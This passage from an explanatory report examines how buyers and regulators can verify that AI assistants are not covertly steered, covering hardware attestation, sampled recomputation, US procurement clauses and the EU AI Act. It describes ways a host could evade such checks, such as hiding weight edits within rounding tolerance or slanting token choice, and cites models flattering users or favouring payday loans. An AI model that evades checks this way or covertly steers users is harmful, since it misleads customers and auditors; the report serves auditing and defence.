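Researchers can examine the software around the model more easily than the model itself. The simulated server runs demonstration models, and Apple's promise to publish covers the operating system, the applications and other executable files but doesn't mention the weights of the models that answer real users.

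Attestation also leaves users dependent on Apple. *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. In principle, Apple could certify a server that reports a genuine release while running something else. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that little public information exists about how Apple built attestation into its chips.

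Apple has an independent observer monitor the checks on new servers, and it commissioned an outside examination of its controls over the system that puts servers into service. These measures make a fake server less likely, but they don't test the answers the servers produce.

### What a privacy design does for output integrity

Apple's requirements for the system cover who can see a user's data and how outsiders can verify that. Several of the protections also make it harder to alter an answer secretly.

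The phone encrypts its request for a server it has checked, so a gateway in between cannot add an instruction. Nobody can change the server's code without making a new release, which leaves a permanent entry in the log. The model files have the same protection against tampering as the code, but Apple promises public measurements only for the code.

It is less clear how far this protects standing instructions, which a company can store as settings instead of code. Apple's security guide includes an appendix on settings that can change while a server is running, according to the contents list captured by ConductAtlas. An auditor should ask whether any of these settings affect the instructions the model receives.

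Apple's protection against targeting may be its most valuable one for output integrity. Apple wanted to prevent an attacker who controls one server from directing a particular person's requests to it. The anonymity that prevents this also makes it hard to serve a clean version to auditors and a slanted one to everybody else, at least based on their accounts or addresses. This depends on Fastly and Cloudflare, which run the relay, not conspiring with Apple. The model could still slant its answers based on the words of a request, as a model with a secret loyalty does.

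Under the 90-day limit, software that favoured certain products could run through the whole Christmas shopping season before Apple had to publish it. The log would preserve the software's measurement, and researchers could prove afterwards what had happened, but customers would already have bought their machines.

The servers delete every conversation, so an auditor looking for a slant has no past answers to compare. The auditor would have to ask new questions or collect answers from volunteers' phones.

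### The move into Google's data centres

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it had built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini and would run the most demanding requests in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel processors. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

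The new machines partly answer the objection about keys. The attestation of any component that could leak user data depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so no single manufacturer could forge it. A public-style ledger that nobody can rewrite without detection lists all the hardware. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe open-source software for the host machines, which outsiders can inspect.

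However, Apple launched this part as a preview and said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers would continue in parallel and that the companies had not disclosed which Google regions they were using. The documentation for the older servers is therefore a poor guide to the newer ones, and outsiders need the updated documentation to judge the newer servers properly.

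### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google launched a counterpart, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run Gemini models for requests too demanding for a phone. Here the phone relies on Google to check the servers. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit by the security firm NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the phone encrypts its data for a key held inside Google. Google's internal systems let a server use that key only after checking the server's attestation.

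Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger with hashes of the server programs. Google put off letting outside experts inspect attestation evidence until future releases, so at launch the public could not confirm that the servers were running the programs in the ledger.

Ten NCC consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 person-days on the public summary. They did not cover the AMD-based hardware platform or the phone apps. They concluded that the system protects users well against a malicious insider, but that Google as a whole could still expose users' data, and that no practical technique would remove this ability. This limitation matters even more for steering, which management itself may have ordered.

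Google's servers also pass each answer through a filter that checks it against company policy and looks for copyrighted text. Attestation can show that the approved filter ran, but outsiders would have to read or test the filter to learn what it changes.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced a memory that would follow users across their devices. If the service uses this memory to tailor its answers, an auditor with a new account will learn less about the answers long-standing users get.

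Meta's WhatsApp uses AMD and NVIDIA hardware to summarise messages that Meta is not supposed to be able to read. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 problems, eight of high severity. Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the remaining eight, which were minor, and published its reasons.

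Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's servers loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement, so a malicious insider could have changed the program's behaviour while the attestation still looked valid. Meta now checks those settings strictly. Many companies also store a system prompt as a setting, so a buyer should ask whether the measurement includes it. Trail of Bits also reports that outsiders still have difficulty reproducing the server software exactly, which they need to do to confirm that the published code produces the published measurement.

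### What a shop can rent

Ordinary businesses can rent machines with similar hardware protection. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google Cloud machines, in preview in June, that use NVIDIA processors. Free software lets an app check the server's attestation and encrypt each question so that only that server can read it. For some of Google's services, Intel can verify the attestation independently. Google describes the effect on performance as "minimal" but gives no figure.

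The appliance shop could run an open model this way. It could not run a closed model unless the developer handed over the weights, so the developer would need to offer an attested service itself. Cai and colleagues point out that trusted hardware helps customers only if providers adopt it. Google's Private AI Compute shows that a leading developer can run its own closed models on attested machines, but Google built it for its own products.

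### Proofs and recomputation

Mathematical proofs called zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust hardware. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the calculation used those weights and the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

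The trouble is the amount of computing required. Jin and colleagues cite systems that need thousands of times as much computing as the model itself. These systems can require up to 15 minutes of extra work for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights, less than a fifth the size of Llama 3 70B. At that rate, a 300-token answer about washing machines would take about 75 hours.

Recomputing a sample of the work takes far less computation. Checking one answer in a hundred against a separate copy of the model adds roughly 1% to the computing required, but the checker has such a copy only if the model is open.

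AFTUNE, a design Jin and colleagues published in March 2026, addresses this case. It covers both answers and fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a customer's needs. Suppose the shop pays a developer to fine-tune a closed model on the shop's old customer-service conversations. The shop keeps a hash of its data, and the developer publishes a hash of the starting model. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. It records the numbers at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the shop, so the developer cannot change the numbers later.

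The shop chooses which blocks to check only after this. A trusted execution environment on the developer's side recomputes them and reports to the shop whether the results match, without revealing the weights.

A small sample can be enough because the developer doesn't know which blocks the shop will choose. If the developer has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the shop checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are clean is about 35% (0.9¹⁰), so the shop catches the tampering about 65% of the time. Planted training examples are easier to find because they have to enter through the blocks that read the data. When one example in ten was planted, checking a tenth of those blocks detected the tampering about 98% of the time or more. Small edits to the weights were harder to find. If the developer changed 10% of the weights in a single step, checking half of all blocks would catch it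 50% to 75% of the time.

Recording this evidence made training 11% to 36% slower on models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the largest the researchers report. It also took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

Answers are harder to check because processors round numbers slightly differently, and the checker has to allow for those differences. When a service uses two-byte numbers, as many do, a dishonest host could hide a harmful change within that allowance, though it would rarely have time to work one out while a customer waits. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least four bytes per number. That would at least double the memory needed for the weights, which is a considerable expense for a host that may be quantizing its model to save money.

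AFTUNE also takes the developer's starting model as given, so it won't catch a preference already in that model. Recomputing the model's layers yields only the probabilities of the next token. A host could calculate these correctly and then favor a sponsor's brand when choosing the token, so the customer would also need evidence of how the host picked each one. Attestation has an advantage here because the program that picks the tokens is part of the measured software.

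Jin and colleagues chose to check small blocks because large models don't fit into most trusted execution environments. That reason is now weaker for generating answers, since Apple runs its most demanding requests on protected NVIDIA processors. Checking small blocks still makes sense for training, which needs much more memory.

| Method | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Overhead | Readiness |
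|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Software listed in a public log handled the request | Apple; on the newer servers also Google, Intel and NVIDIA | No figure given | In use since 2024; Google-hosted part launched as a preview in 2026 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | To Google's own systems, that approved software handled the request | Google as a whole | No figure given | In use; outside inspection of attestations promised in 2025 |
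| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Measured software handled the messages | Meta, AMD and NVIDIA | No figure given | Launched after an outside audit |
| Mathematical proof | The calculation used the fixed weights and the given input | Whoever confirms that the weights belong to the named model | Thousands of times the normal cost; 13 billion weights in the cited example | Research |
| Recomputing an open model's answers | The sampled answers fit the named model | The checker | About 1% if one answer in 100 is checked | Usable now |
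| AFTUNE | The sampled work followed the agreed model and data | The maker of the trusted hardware | 11–36% more training time at 8 and 14 billion weights | Prototype |

Researchers have broken the protections of several kinds of trusted hardware, especially when they had physical access to the machine, so a valid attestation is strong evidence of which software ran but not proof.

### A biased prompt that passes every check

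Suppose the appliance shop runs its assistant on an attested server with an open model, and its system prompt still contains the line that favours the shop's own brand. When a customer asks for advice, the hardware signs an accurate report, the measurement matches the public log, and the named model writes an answer that reaches the customer unaltered. That answer recommends the shop's own machine because the shop instructed the model to favour its brand.

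In the simplest arrangement, the shop's software sends the system prompt to the server along with each question. The measurement covers the program but not the text it receives, so the attestation would be the same with or without the line about the shop's brand. A mathematical proof would also pass, since the answer does follow from that prompt.

Suppose the attestation also includes a hash of the complete prompt, say b81d. The customer can tell that the assistant used the same prompt yesterday and that a friend received the same one. The shop can no longer give a regulator a cleaner version without being noticed. But the customer can't read the prompt from its hash, and the steering still works.

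If the shop also publishes the text, anyone can hash it, get b81d and compare that with the attestation. Anyone can also read the line about the shop's own brand, and only one reader, such as a consumer group or a rival manufacturer, has to notice it. If the shop publishes a copy without the line, that copy's hash won't match the attestation. A check like this could have exposed the line missing from Grok's published prompts while that line was in use.

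A shop that wants to keep its prompt private could combine the attested hash with the auditor's certificate that Lin and colleagues propose. If the certificate is for prompt b81d, a matching attested hash shows that the shop is still using the prompt the auditor read.

A shop that wanted to steer its customers could then move the preference into the model's training or the catalogue. Attestation would not reveal either change, because the hash of the retrained weights would match every time, and unbiased search software can still be run on a slanted catalogue. An auditor who has read the prompt therefore still has to test the recommendations.

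Someone also has to check the attestation, which Apple's software does on an iPhone. The shop's customers would use the shop's own app, which could skip the check and still report that it passed. They would need either independent software to check the attestation, such as their phone's operating system or a browser, or an auditor who regularly connects to the same service and publishes the prompt hashes it reports.

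## United States federal contracts: disclosure as a condition of purchase

No federal statute requires an AI provider to describe its system prompt to customers or warn them before it changes a model. A buyer can require both as a condition of purchase, and the United States government has begun to do so. A company that refuses loses the contract but breaks no law. Purchasing terms are quicker to change than a statute, but they bind only companies that want the government's business, and those companies make their disclosures to the government rather than the public.

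### The memorandum of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. His memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-26-04, told agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum covers the language models that agencies buy, except those in national security systems.

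The order contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and objectively and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

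This exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule, because a developer may build in a political judgment if users can easily discover it. Anthropic's published instruction on how Claude should discuss the export controls would probably qualify. The instruction that made Grok talk about South Africa would not, since xAI never published it. The earlier instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation is harder to classify. Users could see it by asking Grok for its prompt, but most would never have asked, and the memorandum does not define "readily accessible".

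The principle does not cover commercial steering. If a vendor took money to recommend one brand of laptop, an agency would have to argue that the answers violated the truth-seeking principle because they were not objective.

Agencies must request four things from every vendor. The first is an acceptable use policy, which states what customers may do with the model. The second is a model, system or data card, which often summarizes training, known risks and test scores. The vendor must also supply user guides and a way to report answers that violate the principles, which can be just an e-mail inbox. Large developers publish most of this anyway, and none of it has to mention a system prompt.

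An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The longer list includes:

- system prompts, especially instructions for questions on which the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of answer that filters block
- the methods and results of bias tests
- product features that show where an answer's content came from
- training done abroad, and changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government
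- filters, prompts or extra training added by a vendor that did not develop the model

The last item suits services in which several companies share the work of answering a question. But Vought acknowledges that vendors further from the developer usually have less information, and that what a reseller can supply depends on the developer's cooperation. Resellers also did badly in the audits of model substitution, so agencies may learn least about the vendors they have most reason to check. Vought also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible.

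Agencies should state in the contract that these requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. This wording may also help expose hidden violations. The False Claims Act imposes triple damages on companies that knowingly make false claims for government money, and it lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds. An employee who knows that the real system prompt differs from the disclosed one might therefore have a financial reason to report it. The wording does not guarantee that such a suit would succeed, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that calling a term a condition of payment does not settle whether it is material.

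The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

### What the Energy Department made of it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, contains a complete contract clause. The clause applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function, and contractors must pass it on to their subcontractors. For now it exempts management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

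A contractor has to test its system for political, demographic and other bias, using questions that the government has approved. Some of these should be prompt pairs, two questions that differ in one detail. For example, the tester might ask for a critical summary of a Republican senator's record and then of a Democratic senator's. If the model readily criticises one senator but excuses the other, it may be biased.

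The contractor must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content filters that are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. It must describe its system prompts and monitoring on request. It must also give the department a way to log and audit conversations, and must check every year that the system still complies.

If the department finds a material violation, it can set a deadline for the contractor to correct it at the contractor's expense. After that, it may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system, terminate the contract or record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation. A bad evaluation can cause a company to lose future contracts, including with other agencies.

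These terms go well beyond the minimum in M-26-04, but the wording leaves gaps. The list of changes that require notice omits the system prompt, although the prompt is the easiest thing to change. The list also does not clearly cover the training reward that led GPT-4o to flatter its users. The contractor must provide only "information sufficient to describe" its system prompts, so a department should ask for the full text if it wants it, because the contractor could otherwise supply a summary that leaves out an important line.

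The department also dropped the exception for disclosed judgments from the clause that contractors sign, which turns a partial disclosure rule into a duty to be neutral. Its letter repeats the exception in a list of definitions, but the clause forbids a system's default answers from favouring any viewpoint, even if the developer openly explains its choice.

### The General Services Administration's clause

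The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can buy from, so its terms apply more widely than a single department's. It published its first draft of an AI clause on March 6, 2026. The draft would have required contractors to supply documentation on request and give 30 days' notice before changing a service provider (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, 2026). It would also have let the government test models for bias without disclosing its methods (Subject to Inquiry, *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, 2026). Secret tests are harder to cheat on, but a contractor that fails one cannot check whether the test was sound.

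The revised draft of June 17 applied only to language models that process government data. It also divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Each role had its own set of terms for the main contractor to pass on, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The duties would have applied even to companies that had no contract with the government, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Contractors also gained an exception for trade secrets and a chance to fix a fault before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

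GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several revisions but called the duties for developers of downloadable models unworkable and asked for a phased start. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted relief for small firms and requirements based on risk. Will (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the "unbiased AI principles" or to the treatment of open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

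GSA adopted a shorter version at the end of September through a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. The clause took effect on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment.

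The final clause drops the four roles. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that a subcontractor is now a company that handles government data in connection with the contract. Nvidia had argued for this, writing that obligations should follow the data and not "the model's authorship". This test is sensible for data protection but wrong for hidden preferences, because a developer can train a preference into a model, license the model to a cloud host and never see any government data. The June draft would have given that developer its own duties.

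*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a commentary by Law Zava (2026), describes several of the remaining rights. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The contractor must also provide summaries of routing decisions, retrieved sources and other steps, but only to the extent that the system performs and records them.

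The duty to report changes is narrower than the Energy Department's. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes answers less truthful, more biased or less safe. According to Zava, the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the government gets no advance warning. Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025 lasted less than a day, and a notice could have arrived a week later. OpenAI's usual tests of the flattering version of GPT-4o looked good, so under this rule the company would have had nothing to report until users complained.

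### Protection from manipulation, or pressure on providers?

These rules are easy to justify because officials use language models to summarise evidence and draft decisions, and they can't see a slanted instruction any better than consumers can. A government may also specify the software it buys, just as it specifies the steel in a bridge. The original neutrality principle comes close to banning covert manipulation, since it forbids judgments that are both intentional and hidden.

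Critics object that the administration in power will decide what counts as neutral. The order's title suggests which political slant the administration meant. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias. But the final GSA clause also lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", and she fears that officials could label content ideological as a pretext for rejecting a vendor, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*.

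Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, considers the neutrality requirement technically and contractually unworkable, and welcomed its removal from most of the clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology agrees that the shorter version leaves less room for political misuse, but thinks an official could still use its broad wording about accuracy and objectivity to pressure a vendor.

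The critics have good reason to worry. The government may now suspend a model "at any time", while the June draft allowed this only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. The government has also shown that it will use purchasing in disputes with providers. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the March draft followed a "very public breakup" with Anthropic, in which the government wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes.

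Under the longer list in M-26-04, an agency may ask which changes a vendor made to satisfy a foreign or state government, but the list doesn't mention changes made to satisfy the federal government. A vendor that softened its model's answers about a federal policy to keep a contract would have nothing to declare under that item. If the agency then offered the model to the public, those answers would steer citizens, but only the agency would have received the vendor's documents.

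A disclosure rule would address much of the criticism because officials would only have to check whether the vendor had declared any instruction, filter or training goal meant to shape answers on contested subjects. They would not have to decide which answers are neutral. GSA instead removed the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments", apparently along with the exception for judgments that vendors disclosed, and kept the right to test for ideological content. It would have been better to keep the duty to disclose and extend it to changes requested by any government, including the US government.

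### Could these documents reveal a covert change?

The provider writes most of the required documents, so a dishonest provider can leave out whatever it is hiding. The documents still have some value because a false statement in them gives the buyer grounds to withhold payment or terminate the contract. A buyer is more likely to find a hidden change through its own tests and automatic records than through these documents.

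| Covert change | Minimum documents under M-26-04 | Energy Department clause | Final GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line in the system prompt | Usually no trace | Description of the prompt, if the department asks | Notice, if the contractor finds that the line made answers worse |
| Political slant from training | Whatever the developer admits in the model card | Contractor's bias tests | Government's own tests |
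| Brand preference from training | Whatever the developer admits in the model card | Probably missed, since the tests concern other kinds of bias | Government's own tests, if they include brands |
| Cheaper model | No trace | Advance notice, if the contractor gives it | Government's own tests, and routing records if they exist |
| One-sided choice of sources | No trace | Logged conversations | Retrieval records, if they exist |

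The right to test the deployed system is the most useful of these, but an agency that tests it only on political questions will not discover a bias toward one company's software.

A contractor whose software doesn't record retrieved sources may have nothing to hand over. According to Zava, if a required record doesn't exist when the contract starts, the GSA clause accepts a temporary substitute and best efforts to develop the record. A buyer worried about steering should instead require the records before the software goes live.

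Neither M-26-04 nor the Energy Department's clause covers who pays the provider. If a software company paid for favourable mentions in an assistant's answers, the provider could supply every document on both lists without revealing the payment. An agency would need to ask about such payments separately.

### What certificates and vendor audits cover

Private companies often rely on certificates because few can send their own inspectors to a provider. The main international standard for AI certification is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for managing AI, such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks and effects on people, and overseeing suppliers. An annex lists 38 controls, including event logs and information for users. A company may leave out some controls if it explains why in a "statement of applicability".

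An outside certifier checks that these processes exist and that the company follows them. The certificate does not cover the answers a particular model gives. A provider could in principle hold a valid certificate and still favour a sponsor, if the certifier never looked at their commercial arrangement. A buyer should therefore read the certificate's scope and ask for the statement of applicability. A certificate for a provider's internal use of AI, for example, does not cover the service the buyer is renting.

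The other common document is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. Processing integrity comes closest to output integrity, so buyers should ask whether the report includes it. They should also ask for a Type 2 report, which tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, because a Type 1 report only examines their design on a single date.

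Such an audit could catch unauthorised edits like the one xAI reported in May 2025, if the auditor compared a sample of live prompt changes with the approvals on file. It would do little about an approved prompt that is unfair to customers, since the auditor checks only that somebody authorised it.

### Terms a private company could ask for

Federal clauses are public, so a company can copy them. The appliance shop might propose the following terms to the company that hosts its assistant's model. The right-hand column is an estimate of what a customer spending a few thousand euros a month could get.

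| Subject | Term to propose | What a small customer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The host serves the dated model version and settings named in the order and substitutes nothing without consent. | A dated version from many providers; a promise about numerical precision from some hosts |
| Notice | The host gives 30 days' notice of planned changes to the model, filters, retrieval or its own added instructions, and reports urgent changes within a day. | Published retirement dates; seldom notice of new instructions |
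| Logs | The host records the model, route, sources and instruction version behind each answer and gives the shop a copy. | The shop's own log, plus whatever details the interface returns |
| Paid influence | No payment or other commercial benefit may affect an answer unless the host has disclosed it to the shop in writing. | A written statement from a smaller host; standard terms from a large developer |
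| Testing | The shop may test the live service at any time and show the results to an auditor or regulator. | Ordinary test questions, if the terms of service allow them |
| Remedies | Any undeclared change is a breach, whatever the motive, and entitles the shop to a refund and immediate exit. | The right to stop buying; sometimes a credit |

The term on paid influence needs the most careful drafting because the federal documents offer no model for it. It should cover the host, its affiliates and its suppliers, and should mention training, instructions, retrieval and word choice. Otherwise a host could truthfully say that no advertiser had touched the system prompt while it took money for placing a brochure first in the search results. A senior manager should confirm the statement in writing every year. The term protects the shop from its host, but shoppers would still be exposed to any instruction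 from the shop to favour its own brand.

Notice of a model's retirement is of little use unless the buyer has time to test the replacement. Zava recommends keeping test cases ready and running them on both models while the old one is still available. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice of the November 30, 2026 retirement of one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough for a shop with a prepared test. A shop that buys through a reseller should also ask to see the developer's own notice, because the reseller may take time to pass on the news. Even the GSA clause gives a contractor five business days to report a retirement it doesn't control.

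Remedies should not depend on proof of harm, because the shop could hardly show how many washing machine sales it had lost. A refund of the fees for the affected period is easier to calculate. If a host charged €4,000 a month and used an undeclared model for three months, it would owe €12,000.

The contract should also override the provider's online terms, as the GSA clause does. Otherwise, a provider might weaken these promises by updating a web page.

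A large developer is unlikely to negotiate any of this with one appliance shop. The shop can still choose a dated version, keep its own records and run a monthly test. It can also ask for copies of the documents the developer prepared for federal agencies, which are easy to share once they exist. The rest takes bargaining power, which a trade association could provide by negotiating one set of terms for hundreds of shops. A shop that uses an open model can also move to another host, so its current host has more reason to make promises in writing about versions and paid influence.

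## European Union law: the ban on manipulation, logging duties and audits

In the European Union, some duties bind AI companies whether or not a customer asks for them, so they apply even when the customer is a small shop that could rarely negotiate contract terms like those of the US government. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans harmful manipulation and requires certain systems to keep logs. The Digital Services Act makes the largest online services assess their own risks and pay for yearly audits. An older directive, from 2005, bans hidden advertising and covers a secretly sponsored recommendation for a washing machine better than the AI Act does.

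### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on July 27, six days before most of the remaining rules were to take effect. Among other date changes, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

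| Rule | Applies from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 | In force |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 | In force |
| Machine-readable marking of generated text | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market | In force |
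| Logs for high-risk uses such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| Logs for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |
| Extra duties for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act | January 2027 | Not yet due |

### The ban on manipulation, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

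- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

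The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban covers both the company that supplies a system and the company that uses it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so the appliance shop can't avoid responsibility by blaming the model's developer.

The European Commission explained how it interprets the ban in its February 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

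A system prompt that instructs a model to promote sponsored goods and hide the sponsorship is fairly clearly a deceptive technique. A slant that the model picked up in training is harder to classify, because the word "purposefully" suggests an intent to manipulate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the guidelines do not require intent. The Act's explanatory text, in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, is narrower and states that a company need not have intended the significant harm. Under either reading, a provider that had measured a slant and left it in place would have trouble calling it an accident.

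Open persuasion remains legal. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes how the Commission's guidelines distinguish it from manipulation and how they treat personalised advertising. An advertisement is not manipulative merely because it matches a shopper's interests.

The conditions on distorted behaviour and impaired decisions come almost word for word from EU consumer law, and the guidelines interpret them in line with that law. An investigator has to show that people would have chosen differently without the technique. Nobody can show this for a single buyer, but the ban also mentions groups, so a comparison between steered and unsteered customers should count as evidence. The investigator would need the provider's cooperation, or a way to compel it, to make that comparison.

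The requirement of significant harm excludes most commercial steering from the ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the factors that make harm significant, including its severity, context, scale and duration, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The Act sets no monetary threshold for significant harm.

### A novel, a mortgage and a medicine

The ban would almost certainly not apply to a European bookshop that used the covert persuasion from the bookshop experiments, which changed the choice of roughly one buyer in three. The technique would be deceptive, and the comparison would show a material effect on what people bought, but the worst outcome for any customer would be spending a few euros on a disappointing novel.

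Suppose a bank's assistant uses the same tactics to steer a family toward a mortgage that earns the bank more. The family borrows €200,000 for 25 years at 4% when it could have had 3%. It pays about €107 more each month, or roughly €32,000 over the full term, which is significant harm on any sensible reading.

A much smaller loan could cause significant harm if the borrower is already in financial trouble. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that cause such harm by exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, even if they deceive nobody. An assistant that recommends payday loans to people in financial distress, as most models did in the tests by Wu and colleagues, would be an obvious candidate for this ban.

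The price of a product hardly matters when the advice is medical. An assistant that persuades a patient to replace a prescribed blood thinner with a sponsor's €15 supplement could cause a stroke. Under the ban, the harm only has to be reasonably likely, so a regulator does not have to wait for a stroke before acting.

The law is less clear about small losses that add up. If ten million people each pay €5 too much, they lose €50 million in total. A regulator could argue that this qualifies as a banned harm, because the ban refers to harm to a "group of persons" and the guidelines count scale as a factor. The more natural reading is that at least one person has to suffer significant harm, and DLA Piper notes that uses unlikely to cause such harm fall outside the ban. Recital 29 supports this reading, because it leaves unfair practices that cost consumers money to consumer law, whether or not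 they involve AI.

### Logs for high-risk systems

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the company using the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period, and banks must keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

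These articles require much less than the log described earlier for the shop's assistant. They list specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. They don't mention the version of the system prompt, the retrieved sources or any payments, and they don't make a company deposit a fingerprint of the log with an outsider. Six months is also short, because someone who is turned down for a job in January and becomes suspicious in September may find that the employer has deleted the records of its CV-sorting software.

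Most everyday assistants have no such duty, because the high-risk category depends on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit, but not giving advice about washing machines.

The mortgage adviser is probably outside too, as long as it only recommends products and doesn't assess whether the family can repay. A general chatbot that answers questions about blood thinners is probably also outside, if its maker doesn't market it as a medical device. So the two assistants most likely to break the ban on manipulation might have no legal duty to keep the logs that would prove it.

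The list does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. But a company that secretly tilted its chatbot's political answers would be very unlikely to declare that purpose.

The omnibus also leaves a gap for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. The rules cover these systems only if their design later changes significantly, and the law leaves unclear whether a new system prompt counts as such a change. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

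Companies that build high-risk products do gain some bargaining power. Their suppliers, including the developers of the models they use, must agree in writing on what information and technical access they will provide. The omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. From December 2027, a bank that scores borrowers with a rented model can use the duty to demand some terms that small customers seldom get, but the appliance shop can't.

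### What Article 50 makes companies disclose

Article 50 requires companies to design an assistant so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the omnibus did not postpone this duty. For the appliance shop, a line such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant" is enough.

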